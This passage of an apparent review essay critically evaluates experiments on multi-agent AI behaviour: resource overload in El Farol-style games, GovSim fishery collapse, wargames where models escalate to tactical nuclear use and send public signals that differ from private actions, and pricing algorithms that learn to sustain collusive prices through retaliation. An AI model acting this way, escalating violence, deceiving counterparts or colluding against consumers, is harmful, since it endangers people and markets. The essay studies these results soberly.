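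Much of the difference between the baselines comes from the payoff for holding back. If holding back earned zero, as in the classical game, and a successful request gained as much as a failed one lost, the symmetric equilibrium for four agents would be p = 1/2. Overload would then be 31.25%, the same as Mori and Johnson's baseline. Their payoff rule alone raises the equilibrium overload rate by about 25 points.

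The game has other equilibria too. Suppose the same three agents request in every round and the fourth always holds back. The resource overloads every time, but none of the three gains by stopping alone, because demand would fall to two and the agent that held back would lose. The fourth wins every round and has no reason to change. Equilibrium play is thus compatible with any of the rates marked "yes" in this table.

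| Behaviour of four agents with a capacity of two | Rounds with an overload | Equilibrium under these payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed agents request and two hold back | 0% | Yes |
| Each requests at random with probability C/N | 31.25% | No |
| Small language models | 53.8% | Not established |
| Each requests at random with probability 0.653 | 56.8% | Yes |
| Large language models | 72.5% | Not established |
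| Three fixed agents request and one holds back | 100% | Yes |

Mori and Johnson recognise that safety and payoff can call for different baselines. In an appendix they work through the case of three agents and a capacity of one, where the number of winners per round is highest at p = 1/2 and overload is 50%. The same calculation for four agents and a capacity of two supports their case. The expected number of winners is 4p(1 − p)[1 + p(1 − p)], which also peaks at p = 1/2, with 1.25 winners per round against 1.11 in the symmetric equilibrium. Four agents that could agree on a common rate would therefore choose the coin flip for their own benefit. An operator can fairly complain that the language models fell short of this, but the same complaint applies to any selfish players under these rules.

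The random baseline is not a very good safety policy either. It fails in almost a third of rounds, while a rota that let two agents through at a time would never fail. With 100 agents and a capacity of 50, the baseline would fail in about 46% of rounds, though usually by only a few requests. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that a lower request rate would reduce overloads but increase waste.

### Whether the agents moved together

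Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to correlated reasoning, one of the possible explanations for the crowding in the booking game. They support this with a formula for the variance of demand, which measures how widely the number of requests swings from round to round. If each agent requests with probability p, and the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ (0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same), then

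Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For four agents with ρ = 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times what it would be if the agents were independent. Mori and Johnson argue that when average demand equals capacity, wider swings in demand cause more rounds to exceed it.

The large models' average demand cannot have equalled the capacity of two, though. An overload takes at least three requests, so if demand averages two, at most two-thirds of rounds can be overloaded, however closely the agents' choices are linked. The large models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, so they must have requested more than the capacity on average. Correlation then isn't needed to explain the result, because four independent agents that each request about 74% of the time would produce the same overload rate. If each requested about 64% of the time, they would match the small models' overload rate.

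For the groups in which all three agents shared a personality, Mori and Johnson report a measure of diversity, so a more direct check is possible. For N agents, the measure is N² divided by the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of agents, counting each agent's correlation of 1 with itself. It equals 3 if three agents are uncorrelated and 1 if they always act alike. The last column below is calculated from the overload rates, not measured by Mori and Johnson.

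| Group of three, capacity one | Rounds with an overload | Diversity (maximum 3) | Request rate at which independent agents would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 2.80 | 50% |
| Risk-averse | 25% | 2.95 | 33% |
| Contrarian | 70% | 2.88 | 64% |
| Trend-follower | 81% | 2.95 | 72% |
| Optimist | 89% | 2.98 | 79% |

Every group of language models scored as more diverse than the coin flips, which are independent by design. Chance alone creates small correlations, so three independent agents would score about 2.94 on average over 100 rounds. This measure therefore provides no evidence that the language models moved together. The optimists also had no excess of overloads. Mori and Johnson put the optimists' request rates near 90%, at which independent agents would overload the resource in 97% of rounds, compared with the observed 89%.

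Mori and Johnson rightly caution against reading too much into the high scores. Three optimists that almost always request are behaving alike, but their choices hardly correlate because they hardly vary. "Reasoning alike" can therefore mean that agents share a bias and all request too often, or that they request in the same rounds and hold back in the same rounds. The variance formula covers only the second case. The reported figures fit a shared bias better, and the personality prompts produced at least part of that bias.

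These problems need different engineering fixes. Lowering every agent's request rate corrects a shared bias toward requesting too often. It helps much less when agents tend to make the same choice at the same time, which calls for giving them different information or separate random draws.

### Experiments that isolate correlation

Three later experiments from the University of Tokyo separate the two explanations. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to decide independently whether to participate, with a target participation rate of one third. Each prompt included a long random identifier unrelated to the task. When every agent had its own identifier, groups running GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent random choice. When all four had the same identifier,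 the average participation rate did not change, but 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous. Under independent choice, 19% and 22% would have been.

The models behaved as if they read the code as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. The group's loss, the squared distance between actual and target participation, rose to 3.5 to 3.8 times its value under independent choice. If the average rate was on target, the variance formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.83 to 0.93. This is the effect Mori and Johnson described, with the average held steady so that nothing else could explain the loss.

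*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a setting closer to the booking example. Sixteen agents, each with one job to finish before a deadline, chose between a server that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see the previous round's request counts, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups tried the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one. When the counts were hidden, the rejected agents mostly retried the larger server, and the jobs finished sooner.

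In another version, the larger server recovered from a failure and the agents saw proof that it was working again. All five models tested then left capacity unused. In the clearest case, all nine remaining Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the larger server, which completed six jobs while the smaller one sat idle. Together, the two servers could have completed eight. Ezaki and colleagues then put a number in each prompt without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents completed more jobs when they were given different numbers than when they were given the same one, even though the overall share choosing each server barely changed. This is good evidence that correlation between the agents' choices was itself wasting capacity in those two models.

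A shared bias can do just as much harm. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a game in which 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two identical roads after being told which had been less crowded the day before. Average travel time was 64 minutes, against 60 for an even split and 60.8 for coin flips. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers might switch to the less crowded road, about 96% of the agents took the other road and stayed there, and average travel time rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so this was not an equilibrium either. Because the agents' choices hardly varied, a diversity score like Mori and Johnson's could be close to its maximum during this failure.

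The same experiment gives reason to doubt that more capable models generally coordinate worse. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5.4 mini's travel time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, which stuck to one road even without the warning. The warning affected Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash much less, adding about 3 and 5 minutes respectively. Twelve groups of 20 people, half of which saw the warning, stayed close to an even split between the roads and averaged about 62 minutes.

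What agents can see of each other also affects how they play. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, play six games and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could observe. In the El Farol game, more observation tended to lower the group's total payoff, and agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do. In games that reward agreement, more observation helped or made no difference. Ilami and Heydari describe this as a regularity within one model, not a general law.

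### Tribes, and two figures that do not fit together

Mori and Johnson's title refers to "Lord of the Flies" tribalism, after William Golding's novel about stranded schoolboys who split into hostile groups. A clustering algorithm produced the paper's tribes by sorting all 154 agent instances into three types, based on how often they requested, how often they succeeded and similar measures. The agents formed no groups within a game and had no means of doing so, because they could not communicate or recognise one another. Many agents of the same type never met because they played in different runs.

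Mori and Johnson call the types Opportunistic (48.1%), Aggressive (27.3%) and Conservative (24.7%). Personality prompts predict them fairly well. About three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers ended up in the Opportunistic type, which requested in 85% of rounds on average, and 58% of the risk-averse agents ended up in the Conservative type, which requested in 20%. It isn't surprising that agents told to be cautious requested less often. The more interesting result is that no type combined a request rate near C/N with a steady supply, even after up to 100 rounds of feedback.

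The clusters are also hard to reconcile with the headline result. For each agent, Mori and Johnson calculate an overload contribution, the share of all rounds in which the agent made a request and the resource overloaded. With four agents and a capacity of two, an overload requires requests from at least three agents. If the resource overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, the average contribution must be at least 0.725 × 3/4, or about 54%. But Mori and Johnson report that 19 of the 20 agents in their large-model experiments with four players belong to the Aggressive type, whose average contribution is only 20.6%.

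The rest of the type cannot make up the difference. The contribution rates of its 42 members add up to about 8.7 (42 × 0.206), while those of twenty agents averaging 54% would add up to about 10.9. Even if the one agent outside the type contributed in every round, the other 19 would account for 9.9, more than the total for all 42.

The Aggressive type's reported efficiency of 62% looks wrong for the same reason. If efficiency means the share of requests that succeed, as Mori and Johnson's descriptions suggest, four agents facing 72.5% overload could not have had a combined efficiency above about 20%.

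The 72.5% may come from different runs than those 20 agents, or one of the figures may be wrong. Mori and Johnson do not explain the discrepancy. It matters for the claim that larger models do worse, because the large models in games of four were among the best-behaved agents in the study by their cluster figures.

### Twenty agents that could talk

An earlier El Farol experiment had a milder result. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents could move one square at a time, send messages to others nearby and keep a short memory. They had no task and no payoff, but most headed for the bar, and in all ten runs attendance settled slightly above the threshold.

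This population would probably score very badly on Mori and Johnson's main measure, the share of rounds over capacity, because it spent long periods just over the limit. It did quite well when measured by the size of the excess. Which measure matters depends on the resource. A bar with 13 people in it is a little less pleasant, while an electricity grid slightly over its limit might shut down.

Takata and colleagues interpret the pattern as human-like: the agents weighed comfort against company and settled for something good enough. Agents inside the bar still chose to stay put 42.4% of the time when it was crowded, compared with 76.5% when it was not. The setting clearly mattered, since agents gathered in groups before entering a bar but walked into a library individually. But the study had no human players to compare the agents with. Takata and colleagues also found that agents outside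 stayed put much more often when the bar was crowded, which they interpret as waiting. But few of those agents could have known it was crowded, because they got no report on crowding and messages did not cross the bar's boundary. A simpler explanation is that crowding came later in each run, when groups outside had had time to settle down.

The two experiments differ in communication, group size, payoffs, movement and models, so they can't show that talking prevents overloads. Together, they show how much of an "El Farol result" depends on the version of the game.

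### The follow-up and its advice

Johnson returned to the subject about two weeks after the first paper, in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). The new experiment clearly improved on the earlier method, using seven agents, capacities from one to six, and 20 repetitions of 500 rounds with error bands. The agents ran on GPT-2 and other very small models, chosen to represent software on cars or medical devices. None was given N or C. Each model received a string of recent attendance figures and predicted the next digit. Ordinary software turned that prediction into a probability of making a request, adjusted it by a number representing the agent's disposition, and drew the choice at random. In the most elaborate version, the tribes were also a layer of added code.

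Johnson found that the elaborate populations overloaded scarce resources more often than the simplest population did, and abundant resources less often. The ordering switched where capacity was about half the number of agents. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware", and that the same city with five stations should invest in diverse models that learn.

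Seven agents that each flipped a fair coin to decide whether to request would produce much the same crossover. They would overload a capacity of one in 94% of rounds, and Johnson reports 91.5% for the version with tribes. At a capacity of five, they would overload in only 6% of rounds, against 36% for Johnson's simplest population, whose agents request independently with probability C/N and so are already matched to the capacity. The curves have to cross near C/N = 1/2, where those agents also behave like fair coins. Johnson notes that average demand in the version with tribes stayed around three or four even when capacity was plentiful. The low overload rate there partly reflects unused charging stations, which a city would not want to pay for.

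Johnson also cites the earlier comparison of large and small models as a check that coordination failure is not limited to small models, and describes the larger ones as "worse, not better". Johnson had co-written the warning about confounded runs but does not include it with this claim. A blog post, Sage and Weaver Network's *Lord of the Flies, but Make It AI* (2026), went further and described large models as "reliably, predictably worse" than a coin flip. The study does not yet seem to have reached major newspapers or policy documents.

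### Which claims the experiment supports

The experiment still shows that language-model agents that know the capacity of a shared resource can overload it far more often than coin flips would. The groups of optimists, trend-followers and contrarians all did so, and they also exceeded the 50% overload rate that the symmetric equilibrium predicts for three agents and a capacity of one. A designer who assumed that capable models would coordinate on their own has reason to reconsider, though the optimists had been told to expect an uncrowded bar.

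This experiment gives little support to either mechanism claim. The gap between large and small models could come from personality or other differences between the runs, and the cluster figures contradict it. Correlated reasoning does cause failures in some newer models, but the evidence for that comes from the Tokyo experiments, where changing what the agents shared changed the outcome. In Mori and Johnson's data, agents requesting too often explains the overloads at least as well as correlated reasoning does.

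The 72.5% figure is close to useless for a claim about rates. It describes four agents under a payoff rule that penalises waiting whenever there is room. The mix of personalities is unclear, and the models are no longer near the frontier. As in the booking game, the experimenters fixed how often the agents compete for the resource.

Mori and Johnson's main recommendation, to let software make random requests at a calibrated rate, is a claim about what an intervention would do. They calculated how purely random agents would behave, but left testing a hybrid, in which a language model sets the rate and software draws the action, to future work. The Tokyo group's participation task is encouraging on one practical point, because three models given a private random number followed it in all 768 answers. Only instructing agents to choose at random and independently worked less well. Groups with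 a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 18% and 40% expected by chance.

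## Simulated commons and military crises: replications and human comparison groups

When agents overload the server in the booking game, they lose one round and start the next with the server intact. Overfishing in GovSim, the fishing game that two of the risk reports quote, has longer-lasting effects, because the fish that agents catch can no longer breed.

### How GovSim works

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues had five copies of one model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The software carries out all five catches at once and publishes them, and the agents then discuss the month in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run that lasts 12 months counts as having survived.

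Five catches of 10 tons leave 50 tons, which grow back to 100, so the agents can repeat them indefinitely. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with only 40, so the agents empty it that month before reaching their combined catch of 60 tons.

The pasture version and the pollution version, which is set on a shared river, use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the three versions, for a total of 15 runs per model. GPT-4o survived 8 of its 15 runs, or 53.3%, which the risk reports quote as "54%". Claude 3 Opus survived 7, GPT-4-turbo 6, Qwen-110B 3 and GPT-4 1. The other eight models in the main results never reached the twelfth month. Together, the thirteen models survived 25 of 195 runs, or about 13%.

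With only fifteen runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o would extend from about 30% to 75%, even if the runs were independent draws from a single game.

The paper's abstract limits its claim to GovSim, where "all but the most powerful LLM agents fail" to reach a sustainable equilibrium. Darius and colleagues later wrote about interacting AI systems in general, without that limit.

### Whether the result holds up

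In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo and colleagues repeated the lake version with three runs per model. The retested models passed or failed as they had in the original study. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run, and so did DeepSeek-V3, which the original had not included. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller open models emptied the lake within about two months.

Curvo and colleagues report that survival times matched the original, so GPT-4o presumably survived all five of the original lake runs too. If so, it survived only 3 of its 10 runs with sheep and pollution, and the headline figure of 54% doesn't reflect its performance in any of the three versions. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the sheep and pollution versions are harder because an agent must keep track of two quantities, such as grass and sheep.

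*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It covers eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and keeps the lake's arithmetic, but each agent also needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% it did so without any agent starving. The 52.5% is a stricter measure than GPT-4o's 53.3%, so the similar figures don't show that nothing has improved since 2024. The 72.5% slightly overstates how well the agents did, because those that starve also stop fishing.

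Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, got much better results from a similar game with four agents and a pool worth $120. GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and even GPT-4o-mini survived all five runs. The payoffs probably explain much of the difference. Each agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever remains in the pool. Taking $3 therefore reduces the agent's share of the pool by 0.75 points, for a net gain of only 0.25. In GovSim, by contrast, a fish left in the lake earns nothing that month.

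Borah then changed one rule so that one of the four agents, the "king", moved last and could take as much of the pool as it liked. GPT-5 now survived none of its five runs, while GPT-4o still survived all of its runs.

| Study | Game | Models | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Lake, pasture and river | GPT-4o | 53% |
| Piatti and colleagues | Lake, pasture and river | Thirteen models together | 13% |
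| Curvo and colleagues | Lake | GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 | 100% |
| Curvo and colleagues | Lake | Nine other models | 0% |
| Rehm | Lake with starvation | Eight newer models together | 72.5% |
| Borah | Shared pool, equal power | GPT-5 | 100% |
| Borah | Shared pool with a king | GPT-5 | 0% |

Weaker models still tend to empty the lake, consistent with the original ranking. But the 54% ceiling no longer holds, so reports should stop presenting it as a fact about what AI agents can manage.

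Almost all of these runs also use copies of a single model, whereas a deployed population may mix models. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group survived every run. When they put it among four GPT-4-turbo agents, every run collapsed, on average in under four months, although GPT-4-turbo never failed among its own copies. Testing each model separately would not have predicted these results.

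### Greed or bad arithmetic

Hammond and colleagues blame the collapses on a cascade of greed, while Piatti and colleagues blame an inability to work out long-term effects. The latter write in their abstract that failure "stems from" this inability, but in the body of the paper they write only that it "may result from" it.

The GPT-4o-mini runs fit the second explanation better. In the reproduction, each of the five agents took exactly 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. They seem to have divided the whole stock, rather than the sustainable catch, by five. They weren't responding to each other's greed, since their first discussion comes after the first harvest. In one of the mixed groups, a GPT-4o-mini agent said it had taken 20 tons to get ahead, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced the number.

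Piatti and colleagues also tested a remedy from moral philosophy called universalization, which means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Survival time rose by four months on average. In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini's survival time rose from one month to the maximum of twelve.

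The sentence contains the sustainable limit, which the agents had failed to calculate, so this result could reflect either moral reasoning or being given the limit. Testing a prompt that states the limit without mentioning everyone else would separate the two explanations.

Telling agents the limit would be a simple fix for the lake, but it doesn't work for every shared resource. Mori and Johnson's agents knew the capacity and exceeded it anyway. The lake's limit can be divided into five equal catches, but when four agents share two places, the limit doesn't determine who should wait.

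Discussion also helps. Without it, the four best models overused the resource by 22% more. In some newer work, agents govern themselves more formally. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that groups that elected a leader's policy had the best welfare and survival. Rehm let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%. That increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six such tests Rehm ran, and laws made hardly any difference when the lake couldn't feed everyone.

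The framing of the game also matters. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version in which housemates must clear away rubbish before it makes their home unlivable, and they describe it as mathematically equivalent to the lake game. Of the eleven models that played both, three survived every run at the lake and eight survived every run in the house. Curvo and colleagues suggest the reason is loss aversion, the human tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Another possible explanation is that some models habitually name large numbers, which would deplete the lake but keep the house clean.

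Wording can still affect how newer models behave. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove one member of the group, and found that adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

### People in similar games

No people played GovSim, so nobody knows whether surviving 8 of 15 runs is a poor result. Piatti and colleagues measured the agents against the best possible use of the resource and propose adding human players as a next step.

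Human data do exist for the public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a pot that pays out to everyone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compares models with people in an earlier experiment where players could also punish or reward each other. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and people contributed 18.3. But people punished about 1.7 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. These different ways of reaching similar levels of cooperation might not sustain it equally well against a determined freeloader.

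A model can also respond in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), models gave about 35% of their money when contributions were hidden and 60% when players could see each other's contributions. People in the comparable experiment gave only 6% more when contributions were visible. Someone who used the simulation to decide whether to publish contributions would choose correctly but overestimate how much giving would increase.

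Such gaps are common. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compared models with people in strategic games, and all fifteen report at least one measurable difference. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

It also matters whom the models are told they are playing with. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* told the models that their neighbours were human participants. This makes sense for a comparison with human groups, but it doesn't show how the same models would treat other AI agents.

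### Eight nations without a human control

The crisis game that Hammond and colleagues cite comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put language models in charge of eight rival nations and compared five models. The agents chose actions from a list, and the researchers scored each action on a scale from de-escalation through posturing and violence to nuclear attack. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most of the models escalated and some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

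A total on such a scale depends on how many points the researchers give a nuclear strike compared with, say, a blockade, and there is no natural unit for setting those points. The study also had no human control group. If the list offers more ways to escalate than to de-escalate, even players who chose at random would tend to escalate. The result therefore supports the claim that these models can escalate without being told to, but it doesn't show that they escalate more than officials would in the same exercise.

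*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a different game, a two-move crisis between the United States and China. Models and people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on which model played and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or simply state a team's decision. In these discussions, the simulated players hardly interacted. Changing the players' backgrounds did not produce the differences one would expect among real people.

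Lamparth and colleagues' experiment doesn't support a general claim about whether AI is more hawkish than experts. They wrote that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", but some later papers dropped the "can". The game also had no nuclear options, so it provides no human baseline for nuclear use.

### The 2026 nuclear tournament

Payne (2026) ran the crisis game that has attracted the most attention, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed state, and both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out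 nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In 76% of games, a side threatened a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options that meant making a concession.

Payne also added accidents. With a small probability, the software replaced a model's action with a more severe one, and only the affected side knew. Models reached the level of all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of an accident (GPT-5.2) and once by deliberate choice (Gemini). *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only make things worse and happened only once a model had reached the nuclear levels. They could raise an action by up to three steps. The share of games with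 deliberate tactical use may therefore be lower than 95%.

The scenarios also affected how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne reasonably concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another, but adds that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully isolated. Gemini's "madman" personality is less convincing as a finding about the model, because the prompt described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable, and some of Gemini's remarks about its useful reputation for unpredictability come from games in which it played that leader.

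Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne offers two explanations for the contrast. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because it has so rarely been tested. A third possibility is that the models were playing a game that had winners and territory but no deaths. People playing the same game might also use the tactical weapons, and only a human comparison group could show whether they would.

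The answers are not very stable either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. In the lake game, translating the instructions into Japanese had made little difference, so finding stable answers in one game doesn't show that they will be stable in another.

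### From the tournament to the policy debate

Some popular accounts of the tournament give different numbers from the paper. Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats and alerts, and after only 18% of those at or above the tactical threshold. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a popular account of the study, applies the 25% figure to the use of tactical weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) does much the same. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games, compared with 95% in the paper.

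These slips matter less than the difference between what the tournament tested and the question policymakers face. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and presents the game as a way to study how they reason. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a commentary for a defence readership, calls the study more carefully caveated than most headlines about it. The live policy question is whether an AI adviser would push human leaders towards escalation, which the tournament did not test because it included no human leaders. It still gives officials a reason to test advisory systems under deadlines and with several wordings, and would do so even if the 95% figure turned out to be 60%.

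### The AI race, and whether the players followed it

Pham and colleagues, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play two companies racing to develop AI. Each round, a company chooses SAFE, which moves it forward by 1 step, or UNSAFE, which moves it forward by 1.5 and also pays more at once. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything, with a probability of

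q = r × (UNSAFE choices ÷ rounds played),

where r is 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. A company that wins a ten-round race after five UNSAFE choices, with r at 60%, has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. The loser faces no such risk and keeps its smaller earnings.

Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B 685 test questions to check whether it could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up a single round's payoff without error. But it worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time, and the expected payoff only 16.7% of the time.

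The model's choices also changed when the game's rules stayed the same. Pham and colleagues presented the same race through eight different stories and replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q. The story could shift the rate of UNSAFE play by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for SAFE, but it made no difference when Q stood for SAFE. They decline to call any of this strategy because the model had failed the comprehension test for that version.

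However, they audited only Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the comparison with people uses seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Those models are probably better at keeping score, but the audit doesn't show that.

The comparison covers the first five rounds played by each of 340 people. People chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 17% for GPT-5-nano and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. On averages alone, GPT-5.4-nano would look like a good stand-in for a person.

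Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move. The opponent's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people but 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, so people reacted to their opponents far more than GPT-5.4-nano did.

An invented case shows why this matters. One player copies whatever its opponent did last, and another flips a coin. Against an opponent that flips a coin, both play UNSAFE half the time. If the opponent then switches permanently to SAFE, the copier plays SAFE from the next round on, while the coin-flipper still plays UNSAFE half the time. A regulator who made one company safer would therefore make its competitor safer too if the competitor behaved like the copier, but not if it behaved like the coin-flipper.

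### What a comparison with people can establish

A human comparison group is most useful where agents take over a job that people now do, such as choosing a route in the Tokyo group's road game. The practical question there is whether replacing people with agents makes things worse, which can't be worked out from a formula.

Comparing models with people is less informative when the people were also playing a game. Even if Lamparth and colleagues had found perfect agreement between models and experts, they would have shown only that the two play a wargame alike. Experts may behave differently in a real crisis, and the same uncertainty would apply to the models.

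A match between one model and a typical person does not carry over to a population either. Pham and colleagues sorted the race histories into eleven recurring patterns. People appeared in all of them, while Claude Opus 5 appeared in two. People who share a road or a server have slightly different habits, and some of those differences keep them out of each other's way. Copies of one model may lack those differences, even if the model's average behavior is exactly right.

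The operator's prompt can affect play more than the difference between models and people does. When Pham and colleagues told models to play as more or less cautious executives, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's appetite for risk, which the original experimenters had measured beforehand, had almost no relation to how they played. A finding that a model is "more cautious than people" has therefore been shown only for the prompt tested, and companies that deploy the model will write their own prompts.

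To learn about deployed agents, researchers need to compare how a model plays games with how the same model performs at work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) attempts this by relating models' behavior in games about shared resources to how well teams of them carry out scientific tasks. Such a link could make a game useful for choosing models even if no human has played it.

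## Pricing algorithms: simulations that can be checked against markets

Pricing simulations are easier to check against reality than simulations of nuclear crises, because real nuclear crises are few, while firms have used pricing software for years and left a record of their prices. In a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. Economists have simulated such sellers in simplified games, and one group has measured what happened to profit margins when German petrol stations adopted pricing software. Comparing the simulations with the German results is the best available test of whether games between AI agents predict real-world behaviour.

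### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The best-known simulation is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make, and both choose at the same time from 15 possible prices. Under the game's demand formula, more customers buy the cheaper product, and some buy nothing if both are expensive.

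The game has two baselines. If the sellers met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 0.22. A monopolist with both products would charge 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. Both sellers would prefer the monopoly price, but each is tempted to undercut it. By the demand formula, a seller that drops to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns 0.41 that period, and the rival's profit falls to 0.20.

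Each seller is a Q-learning program, which learns from its own results and starts with no knowledge of the market. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the sellers could have charged last period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for every price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future profit from charging price a after the pair of prices s. When the program has charged a price, it observes its profit π and the new pair of prices s′, and updates that one cell:

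new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience, and δ, here 0.95, is the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes picks a price at random instead, with a probability that shrinks over time, so that it also learns about prices with lower estimates.

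Calvano and colleagues measure the result as a profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and experimentation, and the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In their main configuration it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

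High profits don't prove collusion, which economists define as high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and retaliating against price cuts. To look for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues waited until the behavior of two pricing programs had stabilized, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their own rules again. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted future profit of the program that made it, typically by 3 to 4%.

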